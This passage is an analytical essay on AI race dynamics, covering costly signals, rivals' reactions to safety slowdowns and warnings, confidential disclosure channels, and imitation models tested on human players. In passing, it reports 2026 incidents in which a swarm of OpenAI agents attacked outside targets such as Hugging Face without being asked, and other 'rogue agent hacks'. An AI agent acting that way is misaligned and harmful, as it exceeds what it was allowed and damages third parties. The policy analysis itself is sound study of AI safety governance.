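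If a slowdown hurts the leader and others confirm the danger, a rival can tell that the danger is real, but the same evidence makes it look more likely that the leader has made an advance. The rival can distinguish danger from progress if it learns where the danger arose, or if an evaluator confirms that the leader isn't holding back a much stronger model.

A costly signal is convincing only if a leader that had found no real danger would be unwilling to send it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to make good on them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money in advance doesn't reassure them, because it would cost the same for a country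 that did plan to threaten them, and that country would gain even more from keeping them calm. Likewise, a developer hiding a breakthrough could find it worthwhile to fund a new safety institute.

Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that a developer gets back only if it keeps its word. For example, a leader could lose its deposit if an evaluator finds it training in secret. But they warn that no deposit may be large enough if winning the race brings overwhelming power.

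A developer whose training run has failed also gives up almost nothing by stopping it for "safety", whereas withdrawing a profitable product is hard to explain without a real problem. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it implies, and how bad incentives change the signal's meaning over time. If regulators reward pauses, developers will announce more of them, and each one will be weaker evidence of danger.

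### Whether the leader's danger is also the follower's

Even proof that the leader's system is dangerous may not make a follower worry about its own. The follower should expect the same danger if it comes from a training method that both use, but if the leader was merely careless, the follower has learned nothing about its own work.

Suppose the follower thinks its next system has an 80% chance of a serious fault if the leader has found one with a shared cause, and a 10% chance otherwise. Its overall estimate then depends on how likely it thinks it is that the leader has found such a fault.

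| Chance that a fault at the leader has a shared cause | Follower's own risk before the slowdown | After an unexplained slowdown | After proof of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4% | 13.5% | 17% |
| 50% | 17% | 27.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 22.6% | 41.5% | 73% |

A follower that blames the leader's carelessness reacts less to proof than an open-minded one reacts to an unexplained slowdown.

Developers faced this question in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Amodei argued that the incident should not be dismissed as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier developer should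 act as if this one had been its own. By admitting to incidents at his own company, he made a more convincing case for a shared cause than he would have by criticizing OpenAI alone.

The follower's response also depends on how far behind it is. If it is a year behind, it may accept that the danger is real but not expect to face it until next year. It could then keep racing until it nears the capability level at which the leader found the danger, much like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

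### Learning from a rival that quits

Firms also draw conclusions when a rival abandons a project for commercial reasons, as drug companies do when a competitor ends a clinical trial. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, model two firms racing for a single prize. Neither knows how promising the research is, but each gets a private hint at the start. The longer both go without success, the less promising the project looks. A firm stays in as long as the prize multiplied by the expected rate of success exceeds its running costs. The only thing it can see about its rival is whether the rival is still in the race.

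While its rival stays, a firm assumes that the rival's private information about the project is favorable enough to justify staying. When the rival quits, the firm learns from the timing how unfavorable that information was and suddenly lowers its own estimate of the project. If the firm was already close to quitting, it leaves at once and regrets not leaving sooner. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

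Suppose running costs are about 55% of the prize per year and both firms received the same hint. (In Moscarini and Squintani's notation, α is 2, β is 1 and both signals are −1.) Each firm plans to leave after a year if the other hasn't left by then. At that point, it would estimate the success rate at 0.55 a year. If one firm leaves just before then, the other lowers its estimate to 0.50, so it leaves immediately too. If they had known each other's hints, both would have left after about 0.72 years.

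The survivor's curse can make firms quit at almost the same time even if their costs are very different. If the hints were public, the less efficient firm would nearly always quit first. Moscarini and Squintani give the example of "fifth generation" computers, a line of research that teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe all dropped around the early 1990s.

A firm with a poor hint may also suffer a "quitter's curse" by leaving too early while a rival with a better hint carries on. The survivor then knows both hints, and the quitter regrets leaving. An AI leader that pauses takes a similar risk, because its followers learn from the pause while it learns nothing new about them.

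A pause, however, is weaker evidence than quitting. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, firms leave for good, dismissing their teams and closing their facilities. They note that competitors are unlikely to notice a temporary suspension. Competitors that don't notice keep going. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), a firm that misses its rival's silent exit may "win" a project that was bound to fail.

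Quitting a project isn't always a bad sign about the project. *Exit game with private information* (2022) models firms that don't know how much their rivals would gain by leaving. A firm in this model may quit a sound project because it has a better option. An AI developer might similarly stop a training run because it can earn more by selling customers time on the same machines.

A leader's decision to continue is also ambiguous. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) models players who can see each other's experiments but not the results, so they can't tell whether a rival continues because it has succeeded or because it is still looking. They experiment more than they would if results were public. A follower might likewise be too optimistic about what the leader's continued training means, and a slowdown would then correct its view.

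### When the bad news is a danger to everyone

A firm that learns a project won't work can save money by quitting. If the project works but is dangerous, a rival can still win the prize, and the leader's slowdown improves its chances.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, continuing costs 30 and the follower has a 50% chance of winning. If the follower infers from its rival's exit that the project is less feasible, and its chance of winning falls to 25% even with one competitor fewer, its expected payoff falls from 20 to −5 and it quits. If the leader instead slows down because of a danger, suppose the follower's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% and its estimate of the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 25%. If it would lose 100 in a disaster, its expected payoff is 15 both before and after the news, so it continues. It would quit only if it would lose more than 160. Those losses include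 harm to other people only if the follower chooses to count it.

Followers have more reason to doubt a safety slowdown than a commercial retreat, because a leader that slows down benefits if its followers do the same. This is true whether the leader cares about safety or only about its lead. In Moscarini and Squintani's model of a race, by contrast, a firm that quits gains nothing if its rival also quits, so it has no reason to mislead anyone.

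### The argument that caution spreads

The case for expecting a slowdown to make rivals more careful has five steps:

1. The leader has the most capable systems, so it sees new dangers first.
2. Slowing down is costly, so the leader does it only for a serious reason.
3. A slowdown is therefore evidence of a serious danger.
4. Followers use similar methods and will reach similar capabilities, so the danger applies to them too.
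5. A follower that considers its own work more dangerous will slow down.

The claim that the leader sees dangers first is hard to dispute, at least for dangers that grow with capability. The last step of the argument is weaker, because followers in several of the race models accept the danger and still race.

Skeptics mostly dispute that slowing down hurts the leader. A leader that benefits from a slowdown, or from calling for one, might do either without having found any danger. In the worked example, suppose the follower raises its estimate of the chance that the leader is campaigning for regulation or reputation from 8% to 28%, lowers "none of these" by the same amount, and thinks half of such campaigns involve a visible slowdown. A slowdown then raises its estimate of danger from 20% to only 30%, instead of 50%.

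A leader can benefit from a slowdown and still be right about the danger. But a follower can treat the slowdown as evidence of danger only if the leader would have been less likely to slow down without it.

### How people received the September 2026 calls

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, agreed. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by EconoTimes, asked whether this was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". It accepted that recent incidents might have compelled the companies to act, but listed ways they could also benefit. A slowdown might hold off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The companies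 would have time to recover their enormous spending while new training data and data centers were hard to get. A pause could also give them an excuse if their models stopped improving.

That last suspicion fits poorly with what the companies were reporting. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The other motives are harder to dismiss because they are compatible with rapid progress.

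Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic.

The calls were also weaker evidence than an actual slowdown would have been. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes a joint slowdown easier to accept, but it also means a company could call for one without giving up much. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated pause came with strict limitations, and Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

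Critics had raised the same point in July, after employees of the leading companies asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Stopping unilaterally would have been more convincing, but a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first, as in a stag hunt. Its refusal is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith.

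Agreement between rivals makes the self-serving explanation somewhat less likely. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that such consensus was a warning worth heeding because the industry has so many bitter rivalries. The same rules can't give each leading company an advantage over the others, though they could favor all of them over smaller firms, as critics of the July letter suspected.

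Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the September calls for reasons that did not depend on anyone's sincerity. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported him saying that it was up to each company to make its own technology safe. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reported his argument that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to do so. It also reported that Meta had held back its Muse AI for months. On this view, a developer can slow down because of problems in its own systems without treating a rival's worries as a reason to do so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

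A few days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for continuing. According to Axios, he said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Bessent's position shows very high enmity, in Armstrong's terms.

Anthropic's unilateral commitment to admit outside evaluators was the most likely of Amodei's proposals to persuade a skeptical rival, because a company hiding a breakthrough or a failed training run would have good reason to keep them out. Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent. He expects them either to earn salaries funded by people invested in Anthropic or to earn far less than its staff and eventually apply for jobs there. But OpenAI also agreed to embedded evaluators. If the same organization works inside both companies, each can judge from its own experience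 how thorough the evaluators are, even if it never sees their findings about the other.

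## When a verified safety warning makes a rival speed up

When a leader publishes proof of a danger, followers learn that the danger is real, but they also get a hint of how far the leader has progressed. Ding models how a follower responds to both, motivated by Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview. In this model, a warning can make a follower speed up even when the follower believes it completely.

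### The leader, the defenders and the follower

The leader evaluates its own work and privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether it has made a major advance, meaning one the follower might still match in time to profit. Reporting has a cost, such as the cost of outside validation or of removing details that would help attackers. In Ding's worked example, this cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 12.

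A leader can publish a warning only if it has evidence, but it can stay silent either way. The warning proves the danger without mentioning the advance. Defenders respond, for instance by patching vulnerable software, which lowers the chance of an accident. The follower then either keeps to its plan or starts its next capability work sooner, and starting sooner raises the chance of an accident. An accident would hurt both developers.

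Real warnings often reveal more than the one Ding considers. Anthropic published summaries of benchmark results along with its warning, so rivals could see some of its progress directly. Ding leaves such results out to test whether the warning alone is enough to make a rival speed up.

### Two opposed effects

In the example, the follower gains 10 from speeding up if the leader has made an advance and nothing if it hasn't. Either way, the follower loses 3 by speeding up, and another 3 if the danger is real, because rushed work is then more likely to cause an accident.

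Before any news, the follower sees a 22% chance of an advance and a 20% chance of a danger. Its expected gain from speeding up is 10 × 0.22 − 3 − 3 × 0.2 = −1.4, so it keeps to its plan. If a regulator randomly picks one of the leaders that have proof of a danger and publishes that proof, the follower becomes certain of the danger, which lowers its expected gain by 2.4. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the follower also raises its estimate of the chance of an advance to 70%, which adds 4.8. The follower now speeds up because its expected gain is +1.

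More generally, let q be the chance that a leader with proof of a danger has also made an advance. Speeding up is worth v_H to the follower if there is an advance and v_L if there isn't. It costs c, and a real danger adds h. Proof from a randomly chosen leader makes speeding up worthwhile if

q > u, where u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L).

The follower pursues if the proof makes an advance likely enough to outweigh both the downside of haste and the added danger. The required probability, u, is 0.6 here and would be 0.3 without the danger. The proof therefore doubles how sure the follower has to be that it is falling behind, but it more than triples how sure the follower actually is.

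If q is no higher than u, warnings never cause pursuit. The example is fairly close to that threshold. If the danger added 4 to the penalty for haste instead of 3, u would be 0.7 and the follower would keep to its plan.

### Why advanced leaders stay silent more often

When leaders choose whether to warn, the follower also has to consider which leaders would warn. A leader loses 3 from being pursued if it has made an advance and only 1 if it hasn't, because an advance gives it more to lose if a rival catches up. A leader with an advance is therefore more reluctant to warn.

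Suppose reporting brings the leader a return of 4 before costs. The table shows what would happen at three rates of pursuit.

| Warnings followed by pursuit | Leaders with an advance that warn | Other leaders that warn | Chance that a warning comes from a leader with an advance | Follower's gain from pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 70% | +1 |
| 60.6% | 18% | 28% | 60% | 0 |
| 100% | 8% | 25% | 44% | −1.6 |

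The percentages of leaders cover only those with proof of a danger. If the follower never pursued, leaders that had made an advance would warn as readily as those that hadn't, and the follower would gain by pursuing. If it always pursued, so many leaders with an advance would stay silent that most warnings would come from leaders without one, and the follower would usually have nothing to catch up with. The only equilibrium with warnings is in the middle row, where the follower is indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing. There, a leader whose reporting cost is 3 warns if it has made no advance and stays silent if it has, even though its evidence of the danger is the same in both cases.

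With b as the leader's return from reporting, and K_H and K_L as what pursuit costs a leader with and without an advance, pursuit follows a warning with probability b/b†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

In the example b† is 6.6, and 4/6.6 is 60.6%. Once the return reaches 6.6, pursuit is certain.

The result doesn't require companies to decide at random, which no real company does. Ding shows that much the same pattern appears if followers differ in how easily they can speed up, perhaps because some have spare computing power. In that case, only the followers that can speed up easily do so.

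### Rewards for warning

Most of the leader's return of 4 is an outside reward. The leader would lose 25 in an accident, and a warning makes an accident 3 percentage points less likely, which is worth 0.75. The other 3.25 could be a subsidy, good publicity or legal protection for companies that report.

| Reward | Return | Leaders with proof that warn | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
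|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 21% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 26% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without any warnings, the overall accident risk would be 3.6%, so all of these changes are small. They are larger for a leader that has found a danger. Its accident risk starts at 10%, a warning lowers it by 3 percentage points, and pursuit raises it by 4. The risk therefore falls to 9.4% on average at a return of 4 and rises to 11% at a return of 7. Warnings reduce the risk as long as fewer than three in four lead to pursuit.

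Without a reward, a leader gains from a warning only by making an accident less likely. Because it also bears the reporting cost and may lose business to a follower that speeds up, it warns only if it expects the defenders' work to reduce the risk by more than the follower's pursuit increases it. Unrewarded warnings therefore always lower the risk in this model. A reward can lead the leader to warn even when the warning raises the risk. At a return of 7, the leader knows that its warning will make an accident more likely, which lowers its payoff by 0.25, but the reward of 6.25 more than offsets that loss.

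Some reward is still useful because the leader ignores the damage an accident would do to everyone else. The risk is lowest with a reward of 1.725. If the leader itself stood to lose 140 in an accident instead of 25, even a tiny reward would do harm. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, also find that a moderate disclosure subsidy works best, though their reason is that it makes firms' disclosure policies less alike.

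A small reward also rules out another equilibrium, in which nobody warns. This equilibrium exists when the return is 1 or less, because the follower would treat any warning as a sure sign of an advance. Ding considers it unstable, since leaders without an advance have the most to gain from warning and the follower should realize that.

The guarantee for unrewarded warnings fails if a warning protects the leader's own customers while pursuit endangers other people. It also requires the leader to predict the follower correctly. If the leader expects the follower to pursue after 11% of warnings but the follower always does, the leader's accident risk rises by one percentage point. The guarantee covers few real warnings, because publicity counts as a reward.

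A regulator could easily miss the harm from too large a reward. Raising the reward from 1.725 to 3.25 increases the share of warnings followed by pursuit from 37.5% to 60.6%, but the published warnings look no different because 60% still come from advanced leaders. Ding suggests comparing them with confidential logs of all evaluations, held by an overseer.

### A confidential channel

Suppose the leader can also report to defenders without the follower finding out. In Ding's example, the confidential report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. The reward is still 3.25, so the total return is 3.75 instead of 4.

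An advanced leader that reports confidentially therefore gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 3 times the chance of pursuit. If the follower pursued after more than one in twelve public warnings, every advanced leader would report confidentially, so public warnings would come only from leaders without an advance and the follower would have no reason to pursue. If it pursued less often than that, every advanced leader would go public and the follower would want to pursue every time. The rate of pursuit therefore settles at one in twelve public warnings (8.3%), down from 60.6%.

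| Ways to report | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Public only | −0.024 |
| Confidential only | −0.125 |
| Both | −0.159 |

About four fifths of the reduction in the last row comes from the public warnings. The channel helps mainly by making those warnings less likely to cause pursuit, which makes leaders of both kinds more willing to report.

The reward has to cover both public and secret warnings. If only public warnings earned the 3.25, an advanced leader would lose 3.5 by warning secretly and avoid losing only about 1.8, so nobody would use the secret channel. If both earn the same reward, raising it no longer increases pursuit, because the difference between warning publicly and warning secretly stays at 0.25.

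Compulsory reporting removes the leader's choice. If the law required leaders to publish every proven danger, the follower would again see a 70% chance of an advance and would always pursue it. In the example, this would raise accident risk by 0.2 points, whereas compulsory confidential reports would lower it by 0.4. Ding cautions that compulsory reporting may also change which evaluations developers choose to run. California requires some confidential reporting. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, large developers must give the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

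In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a government clearinghouse that would receive reports of dual-use capabilities and pass the important ones to defenders. Hiding these reports from rivals would remove only one of the reasons companies stay silent. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies also feared the government would leak their trade secrets or damage their reputations, and that some findings could expose companies to prosecution, for example if a model inferred classified nuclear information.

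Warnings can also reach rivals directly through an existing channel. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use this information only for safety and security. That rule can stop a follower from copying what it reads, but it can hardly stop the follower from concluding that the sender is ahead. The same brief warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear a competitive disadvantage, much as Ding's model predicts.

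While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In December 2026, they reported the weaknesses privately to the US government and then published a joint statement that left out their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). Without the dates, it is harder for others to judge how fast the two companies are moving, although anyone can now see that their unreleased models are capable of such discoveries. Other developers probably learned more from the statement than the two companies learned about each other, since each had made findings of its own.

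### Does news of progress really provoke rivals?

Everything so far assumes that a follower wants to speed up when it learns that the leader has advanced. As evidence that competitors respond to such news, Ding cites OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics. It launched its own effort, and its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 5.

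This shows how quickly a developer can react to a rumor, even an inaccurate one. The work behind the rumor had resolved a related question about the Euler equations. But OpenAI was also responding to a leap in its own new model's abilities, and it applied that model to mathematics rather than bringing a training run forward. Ding counts a response as pursuit if the follower acts earlier than it had planned, in a way that adds danger.

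*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) found that drug firms invested less in a field after a strong rival disclosed the start of an early clinical trial, and more after a weak rival did. The leader in AI is by definition a strong rival, so its warnings might discourage followers. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that near the end of a race, a follower may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is about to deploy AGI, because it expects to lose everything otherwise.

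### From a warning to a slowdown

A leader that pauses gives the follower an opening as well as information. The example can account for the opening by adding its value to the follower's gain from speeding up. The table shows how likely an advance has to be before speeding up is worthwhile.

| Follower's estimate of the chance of a danger | No opening | Opening worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% |
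| 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 20% | 36% | 16% |

The bottom row is the follower's estimate before any news, when it also sees a 22% chance of an advance. With an opening worth 2, it would pursue despite having learned nothing about danger or progress, and any opening worth more than 1.4 would be enough. A slowdown can therefore cause pursuit when a warning wouldn't, so the condition q > u doesn't carry over unchanged.

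The size of a rival's opportunity depends on how long the leader pauses. A two-week pause does little for a follower that needs 12 months to catch up, as in Gan's two-country model.

The upper rows show why proof matters. A pause alone doesn't prove that there is a danger, so it does less than a verified warning to convince rivals that speeding up is dangerous. OpenAI's August announcement nearly reversed Ding's assumptions. The company offered only "preliminary evidence" that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, but openly described rapid progress in its research. According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, even compelling warnings can fail to produce joint action, and a warning is most credible to rivals that are close to verifying the evidence themselves. Those rivals are probably also the best placed to catch up.

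Ding's finding that advanced leaders hold back more often should still hold for slowdowns that come with proof, because an advanced leader loses more from each month of delay. Suppose such a pause lowers an advanced leader's payoff by an extra 1 and doesn't lower the others', with the return still at 4. Fewer advanced leaders would then pause at any given rate of pursuit, so a pause would be weaker evidence of an advance. The follower would pursue after 18% of pauses, compared with 61% of warnings. An opening worth 2 would raise the rate after pauses to 68%. If the pause comes without proof, leaders that have found no danger can pause too, and the follower may conclude that the leader is in trouble rather than ahead.

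The guarantee about accident risk holds only if the leader slows purely to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, and correctly predicts how the follower will respond. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety. A better reputation is a benefit beyond preventing an accident, so accepting the cost and delays doesn't prove that their pauses lowered the risk.

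The benefit of confidentiality carries over in part, because a leader can pause quietly. Nolan reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks and revealed this only afterwards. A follower can't speed up in response to a pause it hasn't heard about, although it still gains ground at its normal pace. The leader can also report the danger to defenders in private. But the follower can't match a secret pause either. Ding's model omits that loss, because its follower can only keep to its plan or speed up. A real follower might slow down when it sees proof of a danger, which is the main benefit a leader could hope for from going public.

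## Imitation models and their test with human players

In the models so far, each developer works out which choice serves it best. But developers may also copy what seems to work for others. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues model how careful and careless habits spread through such imitation. Han later tested some of the model's strategies on people.

### Safe and unsafe development

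Two developers race towards a large prize that takes W rounds of safe development to reach. In each round, each developer chooses to develop safely or unsafely. Safe development has a cost, c, and moves at a speed of 1. Unsafe development avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, so a developer that always chooses it finishes in W/s rounds. The developers also share an income, b, from product sales each round, split in proportion to their speeds. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a developer earns the following in each round.

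| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A developer earns more in every round by being unsafe, whatever its opponent does, but it risks a setback that wipes out its own earnings. This risk is p for a developer that is unsafe in every round and p/2 for one that is unsafe half the time.

Developers follow one of three strategies:

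- An always-safe developer takes precautions in every round.
- An always-unsafe developer never does.
- A conditionally safe developer starts safely and then copies its opponent's previous move.

The model has a population of 100 developers that race each other in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × the other's advantage)),

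where β is the strength of imitation. When β is 0.1, a developer copies a strategy that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

### When safety spreads

In a short race, the prize far outweighs product income. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a prize of 10,000 in a 100-round race is worth 100 per round, while product income is at most 4.

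If both developers are always unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Two safe developers therefore do better if s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads depends on how each strategy does against both kinds of opponent. With the prize set to 1 and payoffs measured per W rounds, a safe developer gets 1/2 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets s(1 − p) against a safe one and half that against another unsafe one. Safety has the advantage if its total, 1/2, is more than the unsafe total, 1.5 × s(1 − p), or when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

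For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of a setback if always unsafe | What spreads | What pays developers more on average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | unsafe development | unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | unsafe development | safe development |
| Above 78% | safe development | safe development |

Han and colleagues see a case for regulation only in the middle row, and argue that enforcing safety in the top row would reduce social welfare. But they measure welfare by the developers' payoffs. If an accident also harmed the public, safety would be better for society at lower risks than the table shows.

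Conditionally safe developers don't change these thresholds. A developer of this type is already half a step behind when it reacts to an unsafe opponent, and matching the opponent's speed never closes that gap. Retaliation works better in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model because firms in that model earn profits continuously and a small lead doesn't decide the whole outcome.

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and retaliation becomes effective. With the payoffs above, conditional safety beats always-unsafe development once the risk exceeds 25%, while unconditional safety does so only above 64%. Safe development earns developers more on average only when the risk exceeds 50%, so between 25% and 50% the threat of retaliation makes them more careful than is best for their earnings. If a setback also wipes out the other developer's earnings, the 25% threshold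 rises to 50%, so shared danger again makes caution harder to sustain.

The risk of being caught acting unsafely also matters more in a long race. Suppose each unsafe round has a 50% chance of being discovered, and that when it is, customers avoid the product and the developer earns nothing that round. Unconditional safety then has the advantage in a long race, whatever the risk of a setback, but in a short race the lost income is too small to matter.

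### More rivals and uneven networks

With N developers in a short race, safety has the advantage only if the risk is above

1 − 1/(s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

For s = 1.5, this level is 78% with two developers, 88% with three and 94% with five. The level at which safety gives everyone a higher payoff stays at 33%, so adding developers widens the range in which they harm themselves by racing. One unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

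These results assume that any developer can meet and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead lets developers race and copy only their neighbors in a network. Arranging them on a grid, with four neighbors each, made almost no difference. Unsafe development became much less common in short races when a few developers had many connections and most had few.

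The well-connected developers were more inclined to be safe, and others copied them. This happened because a developer's success was its total payoff from all its races, so one with many rivals could do well even with a modest payoff per race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals, the benefit of an uneven network disappeared.

Some simulations also made certain developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race with a 50% risk of a setback, this made safe behaviour much more common among the rest. In a long race, one permanently safe developer in a thousand was usually enough to make all the others safe, if it had the most connections.

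The permanently safe developer in this simulation is the closest the imitation models come to a leader that slows down regardless of what its rivals do. The simulation suggests that others may follow such a leader if they see it as successful. But a permanently safe developer keeps its connections however often it loses, whereas a real leader that falls behind may lose its influence. The networks also contain at least 100 developers, far more than there are at the AI frontier. Cimpeanu and colleagues left out conditional strategies.

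### The experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a two-player version of this race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment and 338 were in the main analysis. Each participant acted as a company and played one race against a stranger.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, with the round payoffs given above. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or if they tied, each player won 50.

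A winner, or either player in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no risk. Before each move, players could see each other's previous move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

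Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. People chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they raced.

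The researchers added the 10% version after seeing early results. Unsafe play was more common in that version, at 64%, and the difference from the other two versions was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But they ran the three versions at different times, and participants from South Africa made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk had no clear effect.

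Theory predicts a much larger response to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafely and then copies the opponent. When imitation is strong, their model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and only 2% when it is 90%.

The sharp drop comes partly from the rule that losers face no risk. When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who are always unsafe tie and can expect only 6.8 units each. A conditionally safe player facing an always-unsafe one stays half a step behind. It never wins, but it never risks a setback either, and it can expect 16.6 units. The model's most cautious result thus depends on second place being better than a tie, which would not hold in a race where the winner's accident could hurt everyone.

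The model comes close to the human results only when imitation is very weak. With the best-fitting value of β, 0.01, a player would copy someone earning 10 units more just 52.5% of the time. The experiment is a poor test of imitation, because participants played only one race and never saw how other pairs did. It is better evidence about whether people respond to their opponent's moves.

### What the players responded to

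When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices made from the second round on. The clearest was that players were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had. Among players who had just played safe and were roughly level with their opponent, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). For these players, a 50% chance of playing unsafe would rise to about 65%. Among players who had just played unsafe, the odds were about 2.7 times as high.

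The coefficient for being ahead was −0.296 per step, and it applied only when both players had just played safe. In that case, each step ahead multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by 0.74, and each step behind raised them by about a third. A player with a 50% chance of making an unsafe move when level would have a 64% chance when two steps behind.

The paper's title overstates this evidence. The estimated effect reverses after a player's own unsafe move, when players who are ahead are somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averages over all situations shows no clear effect of position. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so habitually reckless players are often in the lead, which can hide any tendency of followers to take risks. The −0.296 estimate is barely statistically significant, and only with an adjustment for the player's first move.

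The opponent's influence is also less certain than it appears in the main analysis. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for a different general level of unsafe play in each pair, the coefficient falls from 0.607 to 0.282. The odds are then only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses significance. Some of the apparent response to the opponent may therefore come from differences between pairs.

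### A leader that turns safe

The table combines the main estimates to show how a follower might respond when a leader changes course. It assumes that when two players are level and have both just played safe, each has a 50% chance of playing unsafe next.

| Previous round | Level | One step behind | Two steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 69% | 65% | 60% |
| Follower unsafe, leader safe | 45% | 41% | 37% |
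| Both safe | 50% | 57% | 64% |
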